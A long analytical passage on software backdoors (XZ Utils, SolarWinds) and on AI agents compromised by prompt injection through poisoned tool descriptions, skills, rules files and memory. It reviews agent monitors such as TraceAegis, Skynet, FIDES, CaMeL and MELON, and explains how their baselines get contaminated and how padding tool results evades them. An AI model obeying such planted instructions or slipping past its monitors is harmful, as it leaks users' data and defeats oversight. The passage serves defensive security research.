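XZ Utils is better evidence for anomaly detection, because the compromised software's own behaviour revealed the backdoor. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux machines remotely, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* explains that it would have let an attacker run any code on an affected system. Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found it within weeks. By then it had reached some Linux testing distributions, as well as openSUSE Tumbleweed, which takes in new software continuously.

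Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that most of the backdoor's code sat in XZ Utils' public repository, scrambled inside files that looked like test data. The line that started the unpacking was only in the release archives from which distributions build their packages. The resulting script added the backdoor to the compression library only if it was running on the right kind of system, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. OpenSSH does not use this library directly, but several distributions modify OpenSSH in a way that loads it. Once loaded, the backdoor redirected a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys.

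To find that function, the backdoor had to search through tables of the program's functions in memory, which was slow. On Freund's machine, a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

Freund described how he found the backdoor in a comment under his user name, andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*. He was running small performance tests and wanted as little else as possible running on the machine. He saw that login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, although they were failing immediately because of wrong user names. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, traced the activity to the compression library but could not match it to any named function. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, just after he had updated some packages, his automated PostgreSQL tests had produced an odd error from valgrind, a tool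 that checks how programs use memory. His comment corrected a popular version of the story, in which he noticed that his logins were slow.

Freund could recognise these symptoms because he had used the system before the backdoor was added. The valgrind error was new and followed an update. If his first Linux machine had come with the compromised library, both he and a detector trained on that machine would have taken 0.8 seconds as the normal time for a failed login. But his surprise at the processor use also came from knowing how a login works. Someone with that knowledge would expect a login that fails at the user name to take very little computation, even on a machine that had never been clean.

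Freund's next steps relied less on how the system had behaved in the past. The backdoor stayed inactive under certain conditions, such as when someone started the login server from an ordinary terminal, apparently to frustrate investigators. Freund could therefore compare the program with the backdoor on and off on a single machine. One command that started the server program took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and 0.01 seconds with an extra setting that turned it off. He recorded the program's execution both ways and looked for the point where the recordings diverged. An auditor who has only the compromised version can make the same comparison, but must first discover what turns the backdoor on and off.

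### How much of it was luck

Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". His tests needed a quiet machine, someone was trying wrong user names on it at the time, and he happened to remember an error from weeks before. The attacker had also made avoidable mistakes. The backdoor caused the valgrind errors because it expected a different memory layout, and the attacker tried to work around them in the next release, 5.6.1. A faster search through the function tables might also have removed the delay.

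The valgrind errors show how anomaly detection can fail. The maintainer responsible for the backdoor had caused the errors but was also the person best placed to explain them innocently, and discussed supposed fixes for them on several mailing lists.

The discovery also may not have been entirely due to chance. Oxide's podcast episode *Discovering the XZ Backdoor with Andres Freund* (2024) credits Freund's habit of digging into details. Many people would have seen the processor use and gone back to their work. Freund himself was unlikely to find the backdoor, but it may have been quite likely that somebody would. Suppose 3,000 people run a new release and each has one chance in a thousand of noticing a symptom and pursuing it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In reality they would all rely on the same few symptoms,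 so an attacker who removed the delay would have reduced everyone's chances at once.

Neither case gives a detection rate, because nobody can count undiscovered backdoors. The XZ case shows that alert users can catch a compromised update if it changes something they measure and they remember how the system behaved before. Both conditions become less likely to hold as time passes and people set up new machines with the backdoor already present.

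### From disconnection to eviction

On 13 December 2020, the day FireEye published its analysis, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued emergency directive *ED 21-01* to civilian federal agencies. The directive told agencies with the necessary expertise to start by copying the memory and disks of their Orion servers and searching stored network traffic for new outside domains that only a few of their machines had contacted. This search was a form of anomaly detection, and it worked best for agencies whose logs went back to before the update. All affected agencies then had to disconnect or switch off Orion, remove any accounts that the attackers controlled, and report to CISA by noon the next day.

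The original directive then required agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild it from trusted sources, and replace every password and key that Orion used or stored. For an agency that monitored most of its network with Orion, that meant rebuilding most of the network. New guidance on 6 January 2021 replaced this part with requirements that depended on what investigators found:

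| State of the network | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Never ran a version with the backdoor | Update Orion and tighten its security settings |
| Ran one, but investigation showed that the backdoor did no more than contact its owners | Report to CISA, then rebuild Orion and replace its credentials |
| Ran one, with evidence of further activity by the attackers | Keep the affected servers disconnected, and do not rebuild them before consulting CISA |

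Agencies that could neither carry out a forensic investigation nor search for known signs of the attackers had to assume they had been breached and find a contractor who could do the work. Even finding no sign of a breach was not conclusive, because these attackers restored the files they replaced and deleted their tools. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* therefore advised organisations in the middle row to continue enhanced monitoring.

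A supplement dated 22 April 2021 added instructions for agencies with evidence of further activity to follow before, during and after eviction. The deadline was 16 July, seven months after the discovery. In May, CISA (2021) published detailed eviction steps for federal agencies, covering both their own machines and their cloud services.

FireEye advised against simply installing the corrected version of Orion over the old one. Cleaning a server in place this way would have taken much less work than rebuilding it, but could have destroyed evidence and left any additional backdoors on the machine. The attackers often removed their original backdoor once they could log in with stolen credentials, so they could still have access to a server without it. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy used a feature in the backdoor's code to disable it remotely, but Mandia notes that this did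 not remove intruders from networks they had already entered.

A rebuilt machine that accepts an old password is still open to whoever stole it. The original directive required agencies to reset credentials only after removing the attackers' accounts and other known means of access, since an intruder who was still present could steal the new ones. It also referred agencies to instructions for resetting the master password behind Windows network logins. Two resets are needed because Windows still accepts the previous password after the first.

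### Choosing a date and a clean copy

Restoring from a backup means trusting a past state of the machine, so the administrator has to know when the compromise began. Investigators first dated the SolarWinds break-in to October 2019, but The Hacker News (2021) reported that later findings moved it back to 4 September. A backup of SolarWinds's own network from mid-September would have counted as clean until investigators revised the date.

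The backdoor's waiting period could similarly mislead a customer. Suppose a customer installed the update on 1 May and the first suspicious lookup appears in its logs on 14 May. A backup from 10 May would predate the first sign of trouble but still contain the backdoor. The installation date is a better guide, but it is only the latest date the compromise could have begun. CISA had evidence that the same attackers also entered networks by routes unrelated to Orion, possibly earlier. Restoring an older backup reduces the risk of letting the intruder back in but loses more legitimate work.

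CISA avoided part of this problem by treating programs and data differently. Agencies had to install a new operating system and a fresh copy of Orion from trusted media, and isolate backups of affected versions so that nobody restored them by accident. But they could follow SolarWinds's instructions to restore Orion's settings from the old database, which could also bring back any malicious changes to those settings. Reinstalling software also doesn't remove malicious code in the firmware that runs on a machine's components.

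The fresh copy had to come from SolarWinds, which had also signed the backdoored version. CISA at first forbade agencies to reinstall Orion. It later accepted a version that the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined and found free of the known malicious code. Agencies were then relying on the NSA's examination as well as SolarWinds' signature, and the examination covered only what the NSA knew to look for.

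Users of XZ Utils faced the same difficulty with older releases. The first known backdoor was in version 5.6.0, and a reader of Freund's report asked whether people should go back to an earlier version. Anthony Liguori (2024) replied on the same mailing list that he would not trust even older archives from the project's site, because the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could have altered them. A copy that a distribution had downloaded and stored before the attacker gained that access would be safer than a fresh download of the same version.

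Even copies of Orion without the backdoor carried some risk. The attackers had had long, secret access to Orion's code and build process, and CISA warned that they were probably well placed to find accidental flaws that no one else knew about. Removing the backdoor would not fix any such flaws, so agencies that wanted to keep using Orion had to formally accept the remaining risk and block its servers from the public internet.

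## AI agents that carry hostile instructions from their first day

The backdoors in Orion and XZ Utils were program code, but an AI agent can carry an attacker's instructions in ordinary prose. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something a language model reads, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

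In the best-known form of prompt injection, an agent that had behaved normally reads hostile instructions on a web page or in an email during a task and starts to behave differently. If the instructions are in place before the agent's first task, there is no such change, and every recording of the agent's behaviour includes their effects.

### Text that the agent reads again in every session

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the program that runs the agent assembles the model's input each time from stored text. An attacker only has to insert a few sentences into that text once, because the program keeps supplying them to the model.

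The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, comes first in every session. An operator who builds it from someone else's template inherits whatever the template contains. Coding agents often also read a rules file, which is a text file in a project's folder that describes how to work on the project. Anyone who copies the project also copies the rules file.

Tool descriptions are less visible. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and supplies a name, a description and a list of inputs for each. The model reads the descriptions to choose between tools, so it also reads the descriptions of tools it never uses.

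A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a particular kind of task. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. It reads a short header when a session starts, reads the main instructions when a user's request matches the header, and runs the scripts when the instructions call for them. Agents use long-term memories and document stores in a similar way, usually retrieving only the entries that seem relevant to the current task.

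These differences affect how much of a baseline an injection contaminates. Hostile text in a system prompt or in the description of a connected tool reaches the model in every recorded session. Hostile text in a skill's main instructions reaches it only in sessions where the task matches the skill, so a poisoned skill for everyday email contaminates far more of the record than one for annual accounts. The model also doesn't always follow the hostile instructions it receives. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills and ran them with a real agent on an isolated machine. The intended harm occurred with 94.5% of the skills that hid an attack in code, but only 75.8% of the skills that relied on prompt injection.

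### What researchers demonstrated

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) made poisoned tool descriptions widely known. Invariant Labs, which builds security tools for agents, set up an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected the coding agent Cursor to it. The tool's description also contained instructions to read a file of credentials and a private login key, and to pass their contents along in an extra input field. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the key.

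In a second experiment, the researchers connected a trusted server with an email tool alongside the malicious server. The description of the malicious server's addition tool contained false instructions about how to send email, and the agent sent the user's messages to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack can work without the agent calling the malicious tool, so a log of tool names would show only the trusted tool. If both servers had been connected from the first day, the attacker's address would have been the most common recipient in the baseline.

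Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible, but it reported no success rate and tested only one agent, as it stood in early 2025. Users would soon complain about missing mail, so an attacker would do better to have the agent send each message to its intended recipient and a copy to the attacker.

Memory poisoning lets an outsider leave lasting instructions in an agent without supplying any software. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports that MINJA, an attack published in 2025, injected records into agents' memories with a 98.2% success rate using only queries. That rate measures whether the records reach the memory, not how often they later change what the agent does. Chu also describes a document, found by an agent in a routine web search, that corrupts the agent's memory and alters an unrelated session weeks later.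 The survey lists this among "production incidents" but names no affected system, so it is safer to treat it as a scenario.

Memory poisoning usually happens after an agent starts work, but it can still happen before a usable baseline exists. If an attacker poisons the memory on the second day of a month-long recording, nearly all of the recorded behavior comes after the attack.

### What people found in public registries

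Malicious skills are in a different position, because researchers have found many that attackers published for real use. The counts vary greatly:

| Who counted | Where | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills in two registries | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills in seven registries | 400 (0.27%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills on ClawHub | 76 (1.9%) |
| Cisco | ClawHub | over 800 (about 20%) |
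| Antiy | ClawHub | 1,184 |

ClawHub, a public registry, grew to more than 64,000 skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the figure from the network company Cisco, and Guo and colleagues cite the figures from the security firms Snyk and Antiy. Antiy's count covers a single coordinated campaign.

Some of the variation comes from how strictly researchers confirmed each case. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected skills in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate on an isolated machine with fake credentials as bait. Two researchers then examined the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test would have missed code that waits longer before acting, such as the SolarWinds backdoor, which waited about two weeks.

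*MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 620 skills, of which reviewers confirmed 400. The *Technical Report* (2026) on the skill ecosystem also reports 76 confirmed cases on ClawHub, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. It counts copies of the same skill separately if they appear under different names or authors, so a few prolific attackers can change a count considerably. One actor produced 54.1% of the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and two accounts produced 81% of a collection of 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues gathered.

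In that collection, 86.3% of the skills get the agent to install malware that they present as a trustworthy prerequisite. Guo and colleagues classify this as impersonating a dependency and state that prompt injection is nearly absent from the collection. Yet they also use one of these fake prerequisites to illustrate how attackers adapt phishing into prompt injection. Prompt injection is common in published skills if the term covers any text that makes an agent carry out an attacker's instructions, but rare if it covers only text that tries to override the agent's rules or redirect its goals.

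Some malicious skills become a routine part of every task. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by their goal. The largest group, 34 skills, installs malware. Others intercept every message from the user, register the agent with an attacker's server, or plant more hidden skills so that the attacker keeps access. One sends every matching request, including the user's stock symbols and portfolio identifiers, through a proxy that the attacker controls. If a company installs that skill before recording its baseline, connections to the proxy will be among the most regular events in the baseline.

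All of these are counts of skills on offer, which don't show how many agents loaded them.

### Thirty days of recording

Companies that want to monitor their agents generally have to record their own baselines. VentureBeat compared the products that security vendors announced at the RSAC 2026 conference and found none that included a ready-made baseline of agent behaviour. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, worked with three AWS specialists on September 2026 guidance for companies that already have agents running or in active development. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they advise starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning any detection rules. The article points out that those agents are running while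 the data is collected.

A month is a reasonable period for learning weekly routines and uncommon tasks, and rules tuned on less data would raise more false alarms. But an injection present when recording began will be in the whole month's data. Even one that arrives halfway through contaminates half the record, which was enough to reduce detection to chance in the earlier example of daily requests.

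AWS's *Agentic security*, the introduction to a chapter AWS wrote with SANS, recommends "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve". Agents change often, as their owners add tools and switch models, but if the baseline adapts to them, behavior caused by a later injection will also gradually become part of it, as happens when a network detector relearns from recent traffic. The guidance's most important control, however, is a rule that blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it, which works while the baseline is still incomplete.

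A company could also check the agent's prompts, tool descriptions and skills before recording starts. Automatic scanners help, but they miss some attacks. *MalSkills* reports that 262 of its 400 confirmed malicious skills came from three registries that claimed to run their own security checks. Guo and colleagues tested twelve detection tools. The best scanner designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks hidden in code but far fewer of those hidden in instructions. Some tools borrowed from neighbouring fields were unusable, and one flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

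Their results also show that a scanner can easily look better than it is. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, ranked near the bottom on the full set of malicious skills but at the top on those collected from registries, where its detection rate was up to 66 percentage points higher. One cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominates the registry collection, so any tool that recognises it scores well there. An operator who relies on such a score could record a baseline with a different poisoned skill already installed.

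### What detectors for agents treat as normal

Several research groups have built detectors that check the records agents leave, which are mostly lists of tool calls with their inputs and results. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) treats past records as normal and derives rules from them. It first works out which tools come before which others, then splits the records into short sequences. A language model summarises similar sequences into a rule. In a clinic's agent, for instance, knee pain and arm pain may both lead to the orthopaedics department. TraceAegis flags a new record if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain that leads to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

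Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal records for each. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal records for the clinic agent and 93% for the purchasing agent. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 97% and 93% respectively.

TraceAegis learns more relations between tools as it processes more records, and contamination would last because new data cannot invalidate a relation it has already learned. This design works well when the records are clean, because a rare but legitimate sequence stays legitimate. But if an injection makes the agent read a credentials file before it calls a certain tool, even one record of this could make TraceAegis accept that order until someone deletes the record and restarts the learning. Anagram, the network sensor that stores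 byte sequences, had the same weakness.

*Skynet* uses a different method but makes the same assumption. It turns each task into a graph of steps and dependencies, and trains a neural network on 4,494 harmless tasks to place similar graphs close together. It then finds 150 centres around which these tasks cluster, and flags any new task that is too far from all of them. On a combined set of 808 attacks and failures, Skynet caught 89.4% with a false alarm rate of 0.89%. Replacing the 150 centres with one lost about a third of the detections. But using many centres could also allow a recurring injection to be treated as normal. If hijacked tasks make up a noticeable share of the training data and resemble each other, some centres could fall among them, and the detector would then accept similar tasks later.

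Neither group reports training its detector on records that contain an injection and then testing whether the detector could still find that injection. Their work therefore includes no agent version of the experiments in which Cretu and colleagues planted attacks in network traffic. Chu's survey suggests that the gap is wider, since none of the benchmarks among its 116 papers tests attacks that persist across sessions. Only one person classified those papers. The search ended in April 2026, so later work may have begun to fill the gap.

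### Injections that arrive later

These detectors are more useful against an injection that arrives after a clean baseline has been recorded. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company used to find software vulnerabilities, while the company's staff attacked it. In one attack, hidden text in a project's configuration file made the agent write its report before it verified its findings. No single step looked malicious, but the order of the steps was new. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such planted anomalies.

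Tools can turn hostile after their users approve them, because an MCP server can change its tool descriptions at any time. A passage on Simon Willison's weblog describes a tool that looks safe on the first day and by the seventh is sending the user's access keys to an attacker. A baseline from the first six days could expose such a change. As a simpler check, Invariant Labs recommends storing a fingerprint of each description at approval and comparing the current description against it before every use. Like Tripwire, this check detects only changes made after approval.

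A detector may catch an injection that was there from the start if the injection was inactive while the company recorded the baseline, as a backdoor is before its trigger occurs. For example, the detector could flag the first use of a poisoned skill for preparing annual accounts, but it could also flag the first use of a harmless one.

A detector's performance on later attacks depends on the type of attack. *Skynet* is weaker against injections that arrive through documents and tool results than against more overt attacks, because the resulting tasks look much like harmless ones. In *Skynet*'s tests on the same data, TraceAegis caught 96% of the cases in one benchmark but only 35% in another. TraceAegis is a competing method, so these tests may not show it at its best. A detector that reads only tool names would miss Invariant Labs' email attack even with a clean baseline, because the agent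 still calls the usual email tool and changes only the recipient.

### Two attacked sessions in a hundred

Published detection rates can make detectors of hijacked agents look more practical than they are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, October 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors, including those of TraceAegis and Skynet. In test sets that mixed harmless and bad sessions, 16% to 86% of sessions were attacks or anomalies. No evaluation varied that share, and six did not test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source.

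Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial agent sessions. One was a simple statistical model that used the number of times the agent called each tool and ten general features, such as session length. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. On new sessions, it caught 77.1% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 19.2%.

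Suppose a company audits 10,000 sessions, of which 200 (2%) are attacked. The detector flags about 154 of those, along with 19.2% of the 9,800 harmless sessions, or about 1,882. Of the roughly 2,036 alarms, 7.6% are real, so an analyst reviews about twelve false alarms for each attack the detector catches.

More generally, if π is the share of sessions that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

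precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A false alarm rate of 19.2% is high, but much lower rates cause the same problem when attacks are rare enough. The table applies the formula to this detector, to a neural network that Abbasi and colleagues trained on sequences of tool calls, and to *Skynet*'s results on its combined set.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision if 50% are attacked | 2% | 0.1% |
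|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general features | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Sequence network | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% | 1.5% |
| Skynet | 89.4% | 0.89% | 99% | 67% | 9% |

Skynet would be quite useful if 2% of sessions were attacked, because two in three alarms would be real. At 0.1%, a team that audits 10,000 sessions would get about nine real alarms and 89 false ones. The estimate of Skynet's false alarm rate comes from only five false alarms among 562 harmless tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

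When an agent's baseline already contains its injections, the detection rate d equals the false-positive rate f, as in the argument from no difference. Precision then equals the base rate π, the same as if sessions were picked at random.

Precision also depends on how closely a company's harmless sessions resemble attacks. AgentDrift includes harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks, and the detector based on tool counts flagged 38.7% of those, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. With 2% of sessions attacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were the hard kind. A company whose agents do unusual but legitimate work could therefore get about three times as many false alarms per attack as another company using the same detector.

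### Detectors that meet new tools

Agents get new tools more often than most networks get new protocols, so Abbasi and colleagues also measured how a detector performs on tools that were not in its training data. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

With all tools familiar, the sequence network had an AUROC of 0.936, the tool-count detector 0.879, and a simpler detector that ignored tool names 0.830. The researchers then hid the names of more and more tools. The ranking had begun to reverse by the time about half the tool calls were to unfamiliar tools. With no familiar tools left, the simpler detector was still at 0.830, while the tool-count detector had fallen to 0.787 and the sequence network to 0.674. The network's false alarm rate had risen from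 4.5% to 73.7%.

Most of the reversal came from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. The sequence network represents every unfamiliar tool by the same symbol, but no training session contained that symbol, so the network's response to it was essentially arbitrary. Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely solved this and kept the network's false alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

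Moving to a new field of work was harder to correct for. One detector, which reads the full text of each step, had no untrained symbol, but its false alarm rate still rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% on a kind of work missing from its training data. The researchers also tried resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field, much as a company would tune rules on its own recordings. This reduced the tool-count detector's false alarm rate to between 22% and 31%, but it also lowered the sequence network's detection rate to between 12% and 27%.

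An attacker could also evade the detectors by lengthening tool results. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tend to contain shorter tool results, so the detectors learned to treat short results as a sign of attack. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the tool result that carried the injection, the tool-count detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence network detected none of the attacks. The researchers did not test whether the longer injections would still have hijacked an agent.

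### Detectors that meet a new benchmark

After training on AgentDrift, the same detectors did no better than chance on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of commercial language models. Their AUROC values ranged from 0.47 to 0.52. Detectors of the same kinds reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when they trained on other AgentDojo sessions, so the task was possible.

The text of the two benchmarks suggests why. AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each category of session, and the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and in no harmless one. A detector can score very well on either benchmark by recognising traces of how the data was produced. Skynet's evaluation may have a similar weakness, because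 its harmless tasks and anomalies came from different collections.

Abbasi and colleagues tested only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, and most of the detectors were their own simple designs, so the results don't show how TraceAegis or Skynet would perform in the same tests. Their trained detectors also had labelled examples of hijacked sessions, which a company with 30 days of unlabelled recordings does not have. The study therefore shows that detectors can fail on new data even after training on correct labels, but it doesn't measure the effect of a contaminated baseline.

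One detector in the study did perform well on AgentDojo too. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, prompts a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It had not been trained on either benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with each of two language models. Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, which may have raised its score there.

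The monitor still raised too many false alarms. With 2% of sessions attacked, its precision on AgentDojo would be about 10% with an openly available Llama model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the second figure could be anywhere from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, precision would be below 8% with either model. But the monitor judges each action against the user's request rather than the agent's past behavior, so a month of hijacked sessions would not change what it flags.

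## Checking an agent's actions against its task and permissions

An auditor who has no clean record of an agent's past can check whether the agent's task and permissions justify an action, instead of whether the action is usual. Meta's AlignmentCheck takes this approach. Other designs track where data came from, repeat a session without the user's request, or compare events with written rules.

Some evidence supports examining an agent's actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations, partly on sessions in which a tool result contained an injection. On these sessions, monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation had 0.52, hardly better than chance. A language model wrote the part of each session after the injection, which may have made the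 hijacked sessions easier to recognise than real ones. The benchmark also treats an agent's system instructions as if the user had sent them, so it doesn't cover an agent whose own instructions are hostile.

Suppose a company's mail assistant has a mailbox search tool whose description has contained, since installation, an instruction to send copies of invoices to an outside address. Depending on how the instruction is worded, the assistant sends copies either during every task, even if the user only wants a summary of the morning's mail, or only when the user asks it to do something with an invoice. In both cases, a behavioural detector trained on activity since installation would treat the outside address as normal.

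### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide what the data may influence and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it.

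Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read it. For example, if the user and supplier A may read one email, and the user and supplier B may read another, only the user may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the model's decision to take it. The agent may send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

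Applied directly, the integrity rule would stop most office work, because a single email from outside makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES gets round this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. Suppose the tool description is clean and the user asks the assistant to send the May invoice to the company's accountant:

1. The search tool returns the supplier's email. FIDES stores the text as a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
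2. The model calls the sending tool with the accountant's address, taken from the user's request, and gives the variable's name as the content.
3. FIDES checks the call. The model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the email, so both are trusted. The policy can allow untrusted text in the body of the message.
4. FIDES puts the stored text in place of the name and sends the message.

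The main model never sees any instructions hidden in the invoice. When a task requires reading the email, a second language model without any tools reads it and stores its answer in another variable. FIDES can also restrict that answer to yes or no and show it to the main model, which limits an attacker's influence to one bit.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) similarly separates planning from untrusted data. One language model turns the user's request into a plan without access to what the tools return. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted subset of Python, and that CaMeL checks each tool call based on where its data came from. The subset keeps some Python features, such as dynamic typing, that make it hard to prove, before a plan runs, where its information can flow.

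### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which take place in four simulated environments. They paired each task with every attack from the same environment. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions in untrusted data. The table shows averages over five runs with the language model GPT-4o. The completion rates are for sessions without an attack.

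| Design | Successful injections | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the completion rate falls from 84% for an unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with its checks. Adding the checks to an ordinary agent lowers it further, to 42%. Some of the loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. Most of the rest comes from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with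 GPT-4o.

The zeros mean only that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after inspecting them. They made such corrections when the policy had blocked the action, when it permitted the action, or when the attack had changed only some text. They also labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks. A company that labels its own mailbox and tools has no such list of attacks to work from.

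### When the hostile text counts as trusted

The trusted reference in FIDES is the set of labels, together with Costa and colleagues' assumption that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions can all be trusted. The instruction to copy invoices is in a tool description, so FIDES treats the assistant's decision to follow it as trusted. The integrity rule therefore misses the copying on every task, including invoice tasks.

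The confidentiality rule can catch both, because the owner of the outside address is not allowed to read the invoice. But the rule also flags forwarding the invoice to the accountant if only the supplier and the user were on the original email. A company that applies it to every message will therefore have to ask its users to approve a lot of legitimate forwarding. When the assistant sends copies to the outside address only during invoice tasks, the request to approve the copy appears just when the user expects to approve something about an invoice.

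Companies may well choose a looser rule for that reason. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a sample policy for a tool that posts to a Teams channel. The policy allows any message that the agent decided to send in a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it allows the message if everyone in the channel may read the content, and otherwise asks the user. This lets people share confidential material on purpose while preventing an injection in an email from leaking it.

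The same policy on the mail tool would let the copies go out if the mail stayed in variables, because the context would still be trusted. If the main model had read the mail directly, the context would be untrusted and the policy would trigger a prompt to the user about the outside address. Hiding mail from the main model protects the model against instructions in the mail, but here it also removes an accidental protection against instructions in the tool description.

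In practice, an operator who suspects the tool's description has to vet it or remove the tool. Labeling the description untrusted would stop the assistant from taking any consequential action. The general design of Costa and colleagues gives each model response the strictest label among the messages and tool descriptions the model received, so one untrusted description would make every response untrusted from the first step.

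CaMeL's planning model also needs descriptions of its tools, so a hostile description could lead it to add a step that copies invoices to an outside address. The address would then come from the plan rather than from an email, so a check on the origin of data would probably allow it unless the policy also restricted who may receive invoices. But the plan is a program that a person can read, and a line that sends mail to an address the user never mentioned is fairly easy to spot.

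### Rerunning a session without the request

The user's request should determine what an agent does. If a tool call would happen without the request, something else is probably causing it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this idea into a test that runs alongside the agent:

1. When the agent has received a tool result and proposes its next tool call, MELON holds the call back.
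2. In a parallel run, MELON gives the same model all the tool results so far, without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. In place of the request it puts a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON keeps a list of every tool call proposed in these masked runs. It needs the whole list because a masked run has no user task to finish first and may reach the attacker's instructions several steps earlier.
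4. If the call it held back closely resembles any call on the list, MELON stops the session.

MELON converts each tool call to a vector that represents its meaning and treats two calls as similar if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. For an email, it compares the recipients and ignores the contents. It also ignores the text the model writes around a call. Comparing whole responses instead of only the tool calls raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 0.95% to 17.33%.

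The main test used 629 cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user task with an attack. The strongest attack presented the injection as an important message and addressed the user and model by name. It succeeded in 321 cases against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o, and in six when the agent was protected by MELON. MELON reduced the average success rate over four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%.

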